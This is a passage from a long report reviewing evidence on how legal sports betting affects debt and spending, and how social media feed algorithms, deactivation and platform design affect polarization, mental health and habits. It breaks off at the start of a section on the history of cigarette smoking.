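*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used the staggered rollout of legal betting to measure its effect on spending and debt. The study had to account for people who live in states without legal betting but cross the border to bet, which they can do because betting apps check where the phone is, not where its owner lives. A simple comparison between states would treat these people as unexposed to legal betting.

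Goss and Mangrum therefore separated counties where betting was legal from counties just outside a legal state, and compared both with counties more than 60 miles from one. In simplified form, they estimated

Y(i, t) = τ × D(i, t) + σ × N(i, t) + a(i) + c(t) + error

Y is an outcome in county i in quarter t, such as the share of people behind on a debt. D is 1 once the county's own state has legalised mobile betting. N is 1 while betting is illegal in that state but legal nearby. As in the Brazilian study, a(i) accounts for permanent differences between places and c(t) for changes that affect everyone. The full model estimates separate effects for counties that gained access at different times and then averages them, because a single estimate can be misleading when effects grow over time.

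The spending data came from more than 80 million bank and card accounts. After legalisation, total deposits at online sportsbooks rose about tenfold. (The estimate is 2.36 in natural logarithms, and e^2.36 is 10.6.) The share of households that made a deposit in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from a base of about 0.6 percent. Among households within 15 miles of a legal state, the share rose by 0.44 points, even though betting was still illegal where they lived.

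Goss and Mangrum studied debts using a 5 percent sample of American credit reports. They left the first year out of their averages because people take time to fall behind. The share of people at least 90 days late on some debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from a base of 10.7 percent, and the increase had reached about half a point three years after legalisation. It was concentrated among people under 40, whose credit card delinquency rose by one point. In nearby counties overall delinquency rose by 0.18 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

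Most people in these counties never bet, so an overall rise of 0.31 points could reflect a much larger rise among new bettors. Out of 1,000 people, about 31 take up betting and about 3 more fall seriously behind on a debt. If those 3 are all among the 31, delinquency among new bettors has risen by 0.31/3.1, or 10 percentage points, which roughly doubles the usual rate.

The division is valid only if legalisation increases debt solely through new betting, and if the people who took up betting were not already likely to fall into debt. Both assumptions are doubtful. Some of the extra debt may belong to people who already bet and now bet more. Other people may have tried an app for a few months and stopped, so a quarterly count of bettors would miss them while their unpaid bills stayed on record. If 6 percent of people had bet at some point rather than 3.1, the implied effect would be about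 5 points. Goss and Mangrum call the calculation rough and warn that it probably exaggerates the effect on the young, who are more likely to bet.

The border counties give another reason for caution, because the same division there gives 0.18/0.44, or 41 points, which is hard to believe. Among people under 40, credit card delinquency even rose slightly more near a legal state than inside one. Goss and Mangrum suggest that legal states spend some of their betting taxes on helplines and support, which their neighbours lack. That may be part of the explanation, but it seems unlikely to account for such a large gap. Legal betting probably did push some people into debt, but the 10-point figure is best treated as a rough indication of the size of the effect.

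### Three versions of one study

*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) followed about 4.4 million Americans with credit records from 2016 to 2023. It found little harm from in-person betting alone and more from online betting. Newspapers and campaigners often quote its bankruptcy result, but that result has varied between versions of the paper.

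| Version | Fall in average credit score with online betting | Rise in bankruptcy filings with online betting |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 0.39 percent, or about 3 points | 25 to 30 percent at its peak, about 14 percent on average |
| April 2025 | 2.75 points | About 10 percent |
| Later version | About 12 points | About 25 percent |

The first change is smaller than it looks, because the 25 to 30 percent in the 2024 draft was the increase three to four years after legalisation. The average increase was 0.0001, from a base of 0.00072 per quarter. Because the 0.0001 is rounded, the average increase could be anywhere from 7 to 21 percent. That range includes the 10 percent that the textbook chapter gives for the 2025 draft.

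The later change is more substantial. The abstract of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, as published in *Management Science*, gives the 12-point fall in credit scores but no figure for bankruptcy. The 25 percent figure comes from *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*, a report by Daily Citizen, an outlet that campaigns against gambling. The published study has a different research question, which is what happens when a state that already has in-person betting adds online betting. It also reported a rise in credit card delinquencies with online betting, where the 2024 draft had reported a slight fall.

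The 12-point estimate is difficult to reconcile with how few people bet. If 3.1 percent of people accounted for the whole fall, each would have lost nearly 400 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. Even if a tenth of adults accounted for it, each would have lost 120. Hollenbeck and colleagues found that banks cut credit limits in states with online betting, which could lower the scores of people who never gamble, but probably not by enough to explain the estimate. Goss and Mangrum found a fall of only about 1 point.

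The two teams also got different results on bankruptcy, possibly because they measured it differently. Goss and Mangrum, who found no clear increase, counted everyone with a bankruptcy on their credit report, where it can stay for up to ten years. Hollenbeck and colleagues, who did find an increase, used a measure much closer to new filings, which would show a recent change sooner.

### Where the money came from

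*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop et al., 2024) examined the bank and card transactions of about 230,000 households. People who took up online betting were four times as likely as others to have played the lottery already, so the apps mostly attracted people who liked to gamble. Legal betting did not reduce spending on lotteries or online poker. Households invested less instead, and net deposits into brokerage accounts fell by about 14 percent. This substitution is expensive because shares can be expected to gain value over the years, while bets can be expected to lose money. Credit card balances also rose by $368 more in financially constrained households than in others.

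The estimated size of this effect also changed between versions. In the 2024 draft, each dollar sent to a sportsbook reduced investment by almost a dollar. That estimate relied on men betting more than women, and it would be wrong if men's investing had changed for other reasons during the same years. According to the textbook chapter, the version published in 2026 puts the reduction at about 20 cents per dollar.

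The economist Michael Mandel objects that both teams studied a very unusual period. During the pandemic, Americans saved almost 25 percent of their income, helped by $1.8 trillion from the government, and when the economy reopened the saving rate fell to 2.5 percent. *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (Mandel, 2025) instead compares 2019 with 2024. Consumer bankruptcies fell by 40 percent in states that had adopted mobile betting by 2021 and by 34 percent nationally, while credit scores rose equally in both. Gambling made up 1.07 percent of consumer spending in 2017 and 1.04 percent in 2024.

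These averages are too crude to settle the matter. Bankruptcies fell by 40 percent in the early states. If betting had raised them by 10 percent, they would have fallen by 45 percent without it. That difference would not be noticeable, because the fall in individual early states ranged from 27 to 56 percent. Legal sports betting cost Americans $13.7 billion in 2024, only about 0.07 percent of consumer spending, so gambling's total share of spending could stay flat whether or not sports betting replaced other kinds of gambling.

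The pandemic is still a concern, because comparing states removes the effect of a national shock only if it affected them equally. Hollenbeck and colleagues compared 13 welfare and pandemic policies and found just one clear difference: states that legalised betting paid unemployment benefits for longer, which should have protected their residents. Goss and Mangrum's results are more reassuring because their averages leave out states that legalised before 2020, their data continue into 2025, and delinquency was still rising three years after legalisation. On balance, the pandemic may have distorted the size of these estimates but is unlikely to have produced all of them.

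Prediction markets may make it harder to compare places with and without legal betting in future. Customers buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance. A contract on who wins a football match is very similar to a bet. But federal regulators treat these markets as financial exchanges, and the companies have used that status to offer sports contracts even in states that never legalised betting. Kalshi, the largest American prediction market, reported in December 2025 that its customers were trading more than $1 billion a week, most of it on sport. As these markets grow, fewer places remain without a legal way to bet. In a later review, *Retail Betting Markets*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2026) argue that sports betting, prediction markets and small investors' options trading appeal to people for similar psychological reasons.

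### Does compulsive betting show a preference?

Suppose a man bets every night, falls behind on his car loan and goes on betting. On the view that Stigler and Becker took of heroin, his tastes have not changed and he is getting what he wants at the prices he faces. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy turned this view into a full model. Past use builds up a stock:

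S(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + c(t)

Here c(t) is how much the man bets tonight, S(t) is the stock left by earlier betting, and δ is the share of that stock that fades by tomorrow. A larger stock makes his life worse but the next bet more attractive. He knows this when he starts, and starts anyway because the pleasure seems worth the later harm. He then bets more, although his ranking of whole ways of life stays the same.

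The model predicts that people who expect a habit to become more expensive will cut back in advance, and smokers seem to do this. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers with poor self-control would also cut back in advance, as long as they think ahead, so the finding fits both accounts.

In a standard model of failed self-control, people apply an extra discount to everything in the future. Suppose an evening's betting gives a man 10 units of pleasure immediately and 15 units of regret the next month, and he counts anything in the future at half its value. On Monday he considers whether to bet on Friday. Both the pleasure and the regret are in the future, so he compares 5 with 7.5 and decides against it. On Friday the pleasure is immediate, so he compares 10 with 7.5 and bets. He ranks the same two options differently on the two days, and his bet reveals only Friday's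 ranking.

The economist Nicholas Barberis reached a similar result in a different way. People tend to give too much weight to small chances of a large gain. A night at the casino looks attractive to them if they plan to leave after losing a set amount, because the plan limits the loss and keeps the chance of a big win. When they reach the limit, the next bet looks attractive on its own, so they stay. The textbook chapter cites experiments in which people's bets differed systematically from their plans.

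Rational addiction has trouble explaining why anyone would ask for help to stop, since a person who carries out his own plan has no use for a limit on himself. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026) summarises an experiment by Brown, Grasley and Guido on 444 frequent sports bettors. Some wanted to bet less but had trouble doing so, and voluntary limits did little to help them. Overoptimism was an even bigger problem than self-control. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar. A good deal of the excess betting therefore came from a mistaken belief about the odds of making money, and some came from failure to keep to plans, neither of which requires people to value gambling more than they used to.

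Circumstances could also make gambling more attractive. *Gambling for Goals* (Arkolakis, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used surveys and credit records from South Korea to study young adults for whom a home or a marriage seemed out of reach. Those who cared most about such goals were more willing to take financial risks. People who could never save enough to buy a flat may see a risky bet as their only way to get one, even if they don't enjoy gambling itself.

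### More betting, less approval

Surveys show Americans' opinion of legal sports betting worsening as more of them bet online. Pew Research Center's *Americans increasingly see legal sports betting as a bad thing for society and sports* reports that the share of adults who called it bad for society rose from 34 percent in 2022 to 43 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share who had bet on sports online in the past year rose from 6 to 10 percent, while the share who had bet on sports in any way, including with friends, rose only from 19 to 22 percent.

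Opinion changed most among the people the apps reach most. Among men under 30, the share who called legal betting bad for society rose from 22 to 47 percent. Even among people who had bet in the past year, it rose from 23 to 34 percent. Approval fell as betting increased, so greater use of a technology does not always lead people to accept it. With the pill, conduct and approval had moved in the same direction, which made it easy to suppose that one caused the other.

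It is less clear that values changed. "Bad for society" is a judgement about consequences, and a young man could come to it by watching a friend lose his savings, without any change in his standards. Moral acceptability is a separate question. About seven in ten Americans told Gallup in 2018, the year of the ruling, that gambling was morally acceptable, so the betting apps that spread afterwards did not cause this acceptance. Many people also distinguish between thinking betting is harmful and wanting it banned. A 2025 poll cited by Mandel found 59 percent in favour of legal sports betting in their own state and 22 percent against, although more respondents thought its effect on society was negative than positive. AIBM, a research institute concerned with boys and men, reports that 63 percent want a ban on sportsbook advertisements during live games.

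### Who changed, and for how long

Betting behaviour clearly changed after 2018, but only for a minority. About one in ten adults and about one in five men under 30 bet on sport online in a given year. Heavy gamblers supply much of the revenue. Daily Citizen, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the sportsbook PointsBet made 70 percent of its profits in 2019 from 0.5 percent of its customers. Stated views of betting became more critical across a much wider group, including people who never bet.

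The apps are still legal and growing, so the American evidence cannot show whether people would stop betting without them. Norway's removal of its slot machines is a closer test. Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026) found that deposits per bettor have been flat since 2022 and that growth now comes from new customers. This is evidence against the idea that the typical bettor needs ever larger stakes, though an inflow of cautious beginners could keep the average flat even if long-time bettors are betting more.

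Companies intended this change in behaviour more directly than in any earlier case in this report. Slot machine designers wanted people to spend more time on the device, and sportsbooks wanted more bets. The judges who made the American market possible were ruling on the powers of the states. The number of young men who think the industry's product is bad for society also doubled, which the industry presumably did not intend.

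## Social platforms

Social platforms carry stories and political messages, as television does, and earn more the longer people stay, as slot machines do. Unlike a broadcaster, which sends everyone the same programme, a platform keeps changing what each person sees based on what that person and others have just done.

### How the loop works

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will click, watch or respond to. When someone opens X, formerly Twitter, the system collects recent posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows and half from strangers. It estimates the chance that this user will like each post, repost it or reply to it, and combines the chances into a score:

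score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(repost) + w3 × P(reply) + ...

The company chooses the weight that each kind of response carries in ranking posts. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01, or 0.185. A post insulting the user's favourite politician has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.425 and appears higher. If the user replies angrily, the system will predict more replies to such posts and show more of them. The author of the insult sees that it got more attention than usual and may write another.

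Ranking influences what people read, and likes and replies influence what they write. Time spent on the platform also replaces other activities. Researchers can study ranking by reordering the feeds of active users, and social reward by tracking what people write after others approve of their posts. Studies that pay people to leave a platform measure the combined effect of losing the posts and likes and gaining free time.

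### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part.

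The chronological feed changed how long people spent on the platform and what they saw there. The project's press release, in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, reports that participants with the usual feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, so the change reduced their time by about a fifth. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed them 43 percent less uncivil content but 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources.

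Participants' political attitudes did not detectably change. The main measure was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Two related experiments on Facebook also found no effect on this gap. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts, which cut the political news participants saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news. In the other, researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

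These experiments could detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, but not a much smaller one. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The experiments could therefore have missed an effect equal to about a year of that growth. (The growth also began long before Facebook existed, so social media cannot have started it.)

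Researchers later disputed what the chronological feed had been compared with. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its usual feed around the election, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during this period.

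That could account for much of the difference in untrustworthy content. The usual feed showed about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had removed 24 percent of the untrustworthy posts it would otherwise have shown, it would normally have shown 78, which is 22 percent fewer than the chronological feed rather than 41 percent fewer. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall may have had other causes.

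The dispute matters less for the result on attitudes, since Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the normal algorithm makes people more polarized. But the experiment did compare a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook. Outsiders could not have known this, because platforms do not announce most changes to their algorithms. Michael Wagner, who observed the collaboration as an independent academic, made a related criticism. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Wagner considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had limited the researchers' independence.

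### Reranking hostile posts on X

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how much hostile or antidemocratic political content participants saw on X. They built a browser extension, which did not require X's cooperation, to intercept each participant's feed and send it to a language model. The model flagged political posts that contained at least four of eight kinds of such content, including contempt for the other party and support for political violence. The extension then moved the flagged posts down the feed, or added more of them, before the page appeared.

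In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and began reranking social media feeds after the third day. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group did, while those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers say each shift equals about three years of the national trend. The final version of the paper, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gives the effect as two points in either direction.

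These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warmer group ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. It is also puzzling that the two effects were similar in size, because the extension changed one group's feeds much more than the other's. Participants normally saw roughly 17 hostile posts a day. The extension removed about 15 of these in one group but added only about 4 in the other. Either adding a hostile post has a much larger effect than removing one, or chance made the effects look more alike than they are.

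Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while using X, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody followed the participants long enough to find out whether the change in warmth lasted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) used the same method on a larger scale. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and another added news from reliable sources on topics the user already followed. Together the five reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy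 for the other side or support for political violence. People with the alternative feeds used Facebook and Reddit slightly less but X slightly more, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce use of a platform.

This experiment was also limited because the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though those who dropped out were similar to those who stayed. Still, the small effect appeared even with six months of treatment, so it doesn't seem to depend on the feed's novelty.

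### Switching an algorithm on

Facebook users in 2020 had been using an algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm had already changed their opinions, switching it off for three months might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

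People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Among people who switched the algorithm off, the index changed by only 0.02, which is not distinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

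The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. It also favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts. An algorithm can therefore continue to influence what people read after they stop using it.

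Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effect persists is an inference from the accounts people followed. People who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but people who avoid algorithms may react to them differently in ways that a survey does not record.

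### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from describing results as either an effect or no effect. Stray and colleagues found that polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is slightly too small a change for the Facebook experiments to have reliably detected. The teams used different indices, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but the results are consistent with reordering a feed having a small effect on how people feel about the other party.

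The interventions also differed. Piccardi and colleagues selected the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas a chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones. Politics made up only about 14 percent of Facebook feeds in 2020, compared with 32 percent of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X. (They had left out people who saw very little politics.)

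The results also depend on what the researchers asked. Opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are easier to change than loyalty to a party. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions but not on partisanship, and mostly among Republicans and independents. Similarly, Fox News in 2000 influenced people who were already open to its message.

All of these experiments are limited because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If a whole country's feeds promoted calmer posts, politicians and journalists would have reason to write differently, and a user's friends would change too. Changing the algorithm for everyone could therefore have a larger effect than these experiments found, but nobody has measured it.

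### Likes and outrage

People also learn what to write from the responses they get on a platform. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2021) used software to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They then checked whether people expressed more outrage after their earlier outrage had received likes and shares.

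The effect was small. Someone who usually got 5 likes or shares for a tweet, and then got 10 for an outraged one, would express about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. This could add up over months, but the tweets alone cannot show that likes were the cause, because a political scandal could make people angrier for several days and also make their followers readier to approve. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated platform where they controlled the feedback. Participants who got more approval for outrage chose to express more of it.

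Users also copied the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes had less effect on how much outrage users expressed, because users could see what their group expected without learning it from the reaction to each post. Copying others in this way is more like picking up an accent, to use Bowles's comparison, than responding to a slot machine's rewards.

People who write angry posts may not be angry. In later research, Brady's team asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing particular posts, and found that readers tended to overestimate their outrage. So a platform could change a social norm without changing many private opinions, as Paluck's radio drama did in Rwanda. For example, if ten people in a town exaggerate their anger to get likes, their neighbours may conclude that the town is furious and that moderate opinions are unwelcome.

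In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This comparison was exploratory and covers only readers' behaviour. Still, it suggests that an algorithm could promote political arguments in general without favouring the most hostile ones.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay people to close their accounts for a few weeks. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,844 Facebook users and paid some of them to leave for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarized, and reported feeling slightly better.

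Polarization fell by 0.10 standard deviations for opinions on issues and by 0.06 for feelings towards the other party, though the smaller reduction could have been due to chance.

The 2020 experiment was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Allcott, Gentzkow and their colleagues paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week. Because both groups had to leave for at least a week, they were less likely to differ in who agreed to take part.

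This time, opinions on issues hardly changed. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations for both platforms, but neither drop met the researchers' standard for significance. The point estimates are close to the effect Stray and colleagues later found by reordering feeds. Allcott and colleagues suggest that during a presidential election, people who leave Facebook still hear about politics from other sources.

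People's knowledge changed more. Those who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on questions about recent news, which is nearly a fifth of the gap between college graduates and other people. They may have become slightly better at recognising false stories, though this result was not statistically significant either. They also signed fewer petitions and posted less about politics, but were just as likely to vote.

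These effects partly depend on what people do instead of using the platform. In 2020, people who left Facebook replaced about a quarter of the time they had spent on it with Instagram, other social apps and news apps. People who left Instagram replaced 57 percent of their time, almost all of it with other social apps. An experiment on leaving Instagram is therefore largely a test of moving to its competitors. If TikTok and YouTube affect people in much the same way, leaving Instagram will appear to have little effect even if social media as a whole has a large one.

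Lower use was one effect that clearly outlasted the payments. Between the election and the end of December, people who had left Facebook for six weeks used it 23 percent less than the comparison group, and those who had left Instagram used it 15 percent less. Some may have lost the habit or found they didn't miss the platform.

### The dispute over young people's mental health

Depression and anxiety among teenagers rose in the United States and several other countries in the early 2010s, around the time most teenagers got smartphones. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media was a major cause, especially for girls. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in *Nature* that most research had found small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already unhappy may use social media more.

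The best natural experiment is Facebook's early expansion. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges one group at a time over the next two and a half years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared students' answers to a national health survey at colleges with and without Facebook during this period. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The pattern suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. For instance, the effect was larger among students who lived off campus and might feel left out.

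This is good evidence of harm, but not of harm from recommender systems. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, and few students could use the site on a phone. The students were also adults, so the result may not apply to 12-year-olds using a video app today.

The college study does have an advantage over the deactivation experiments. Facebook arrived for a whole college at once, so the estimate includes any harm to students who stayed off it, such as missing invitations. A person who deactivates an account alone still lives among people who use the platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports that in the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram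 effect came mainly from women under 25, as Haidt's argument would predict, though this analysis was exploratory and the experiment included nobody under 18.

Recent studies of younger people disagree. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When children used social media more than their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to increase the following year. Symptoms did not predict later use, so the result is hard to explain as unhappy children turning to their phones. But a 2026 study of about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14, by Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester, found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

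Both teams compared children with themselves over time, but this method cannot rule out the effects of other things that changed at the same time. A girl who falls out with her friends may spend more evenings online and become depressed a few months later, even if the time online did not harm her. An average can also hide opposite effects, if social media helps some isolated teenagers and harms those who are bullied there.

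In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who had used them since childhood. US federal law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on features such as endless scrolling and videos that start automatically. The jury had to decide whether the design was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in harming her. The verdict supports the claim that design can harm a user, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

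Overall, the evidence that social media does a small average harm to young adults is stronger than the evidence that it is the main cause of the rise in teenage depression. A small average effect can still include serious harm to a minority. The argument for minimum-age laws therefore depends partly on how much risk a society will accept while the evidence is uncertain.

### Using it more than they want to

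Many people say they spend too much time on social media but keep doing it. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured this in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers. Others got no payment, but were given an app that let them set their own daily limits.

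Paying people to use social media less cut their use by nearly an hour a day. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Letting people set limits on their own use reduced it by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. As with gambling, people who want limits on themselves probably have trouble keeping to their plans.

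Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then used these results in a model of habit and temptation to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. By that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps would spend 69 if they could keep to the plans they make in advance. The exact figure depends on the model, unlike the evidence that people want limits on their use.

As with the gambler who decides on Monday not to bet on Friday, the extra half hour does not show that a person has come to value social media more. The limits seem to have worked better here than for frequent sports bettors, who may have had a stronger habit.

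### Staying because others stay

Some people keep using a platform they dislike because quitting on their own would cut them off from their friends, not because they lack self-control. A collective trap is a product that people use mainly because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually treat these amounts as a measure of how much the students benefited from the platforms.

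The researchers then asked about a month in which other students at the same university would leave too. Many students no longer wanted payment. On average, students were willing to pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. They had reason to answer honestly because their choices could have real consequences.

Simple arithmetic shows how both answers can be true. Give the world in which nobody uses TikTok a value of 0. Since the average student would pay $28 to get there, the world in which everyone uses it is worth −28. Leaving alone is $59 worse than that, or −87. The student therefore ranks the three situations in this order:

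1. Nobody uses TikTok (0).
2. Everyone uses it (−28).
3. Everyone uses it except me (−87).

An individual cannot choose the best of these options, only between the last two, so everyone sensibly stays. A company that looks only at its number of users will conclude that they like the product. Limiting one's own use does not help, because the problem is other people's use.

Many students do like the platforms, although the averages don't show it. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that about 64 percent of TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users are worse off because the platform exists. Students may also welcome a month without TikTok as a shared break but object to losing it permanently. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that wide use does not prove approval. It also fits the college study, in which Facebook may have harmed some students by changing the social life around them.

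People can be caught in this kind of trap without their preferences having changed. A student may always have preferred spending an evening with friends to watching short videos, but when those friends are all on TikTok, the student can no longer spend the evening with them.

### Conduct, opinions and habits

Social platforms have clearly changed how people behave. People spend a lot of time on them, and experiments show that platform design affects how long users stay, whom they follow and how they write. Some of this behaviour goes against what users say they want.

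Stated opinions have changed less. X's algorithm moved some people to the right on current issues, and reordering feeds changed feelings towards the other party by one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale. None of the experiments found a change in party identity, and hardly any measured people's general standards of right and wrong. An effect on values could take years and spread through whole societies, in which case a seven-week experiment would miss it.

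Some effects last, at least for a while, after people stop using a platform or algorithm. People who had been paid to leave Facebook were still using it less almost two months later. The conservative accounts that people began to follow on X could also keep influencing them for as long as they stayed on the platform. But researchers have not shown that changes in how warmly people feel towards a party last after they return to the normal feed.

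Billions of people use social platforms, and about a quarter of American adults call them their main source of news. Such wide use makes small effects important, but it also leaves researchers without a comparison group like the colleges that did not yet have Facebook in 2005.

The companies intended people to spend more time on their platforms, but there is less evidence that they intended to change anyone's opinions. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, so the bias may have begun as a by-product of predicting engagement. Meta, however, deliberately tried to alter what people saw about an election when it made emergency changes in 2020. A company that can do this for a few weeks can also keep doing it to favour views it chooses, and its users might not find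 out.

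## What has reversed such changes

Globo, Fox News and the betting apps are all still operating, so other cases are better evidence of how a change can be undone. German radio's effect reversed in five weeks in 1933, but only because a new government had seized the stations. The decline of the cigarette is the best-documented reversal in democracies. Norway's removal of its slot machines was faster. Australia has so far had little success in getting children off social media.

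### How Americans came to smoke

In 1900, most American tobacco users chewed tobacco or smoked pipes and cigars, and Americans smoked only about 54 cigarettes per adult. In 1963, they smoked 4,345. A skilled worker could roll about 3,000 cigarettes a day, but the machine that James Bonsack patented in 1881 could make around 120,000, which made cigarettes cheaper. Farmers had also learned to cure tobacco with hot air, which makes the smoke milder and easier to inhale. Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds, so the new cigarettes were also more addictive.

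Manufacturers now needed more customers. R.J. Reynolds launched Camel in 1913 with a national advertising campaign, and its competitors later advertised to women, whom custom had discouraged from smoking in public. In both world wars, the army gave soldiers cigarettes. Kelly Bedard and Olivier Deschênes (2006) compared generations of men with different rates of military service. They attributed 35 to 79 percent of veterans' excess deaths from heart disease and lung cancer to smoking that began in the military.

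These men went on smoking long after the free supply ended. By Bowles's test, that suggests a change in preference, but addiction can also keep people doing something they would rather stop. In 2015 about two-thirds of American smokers said in a government survey that they wanted to quit.

### From medical evidence to smoke-free laws

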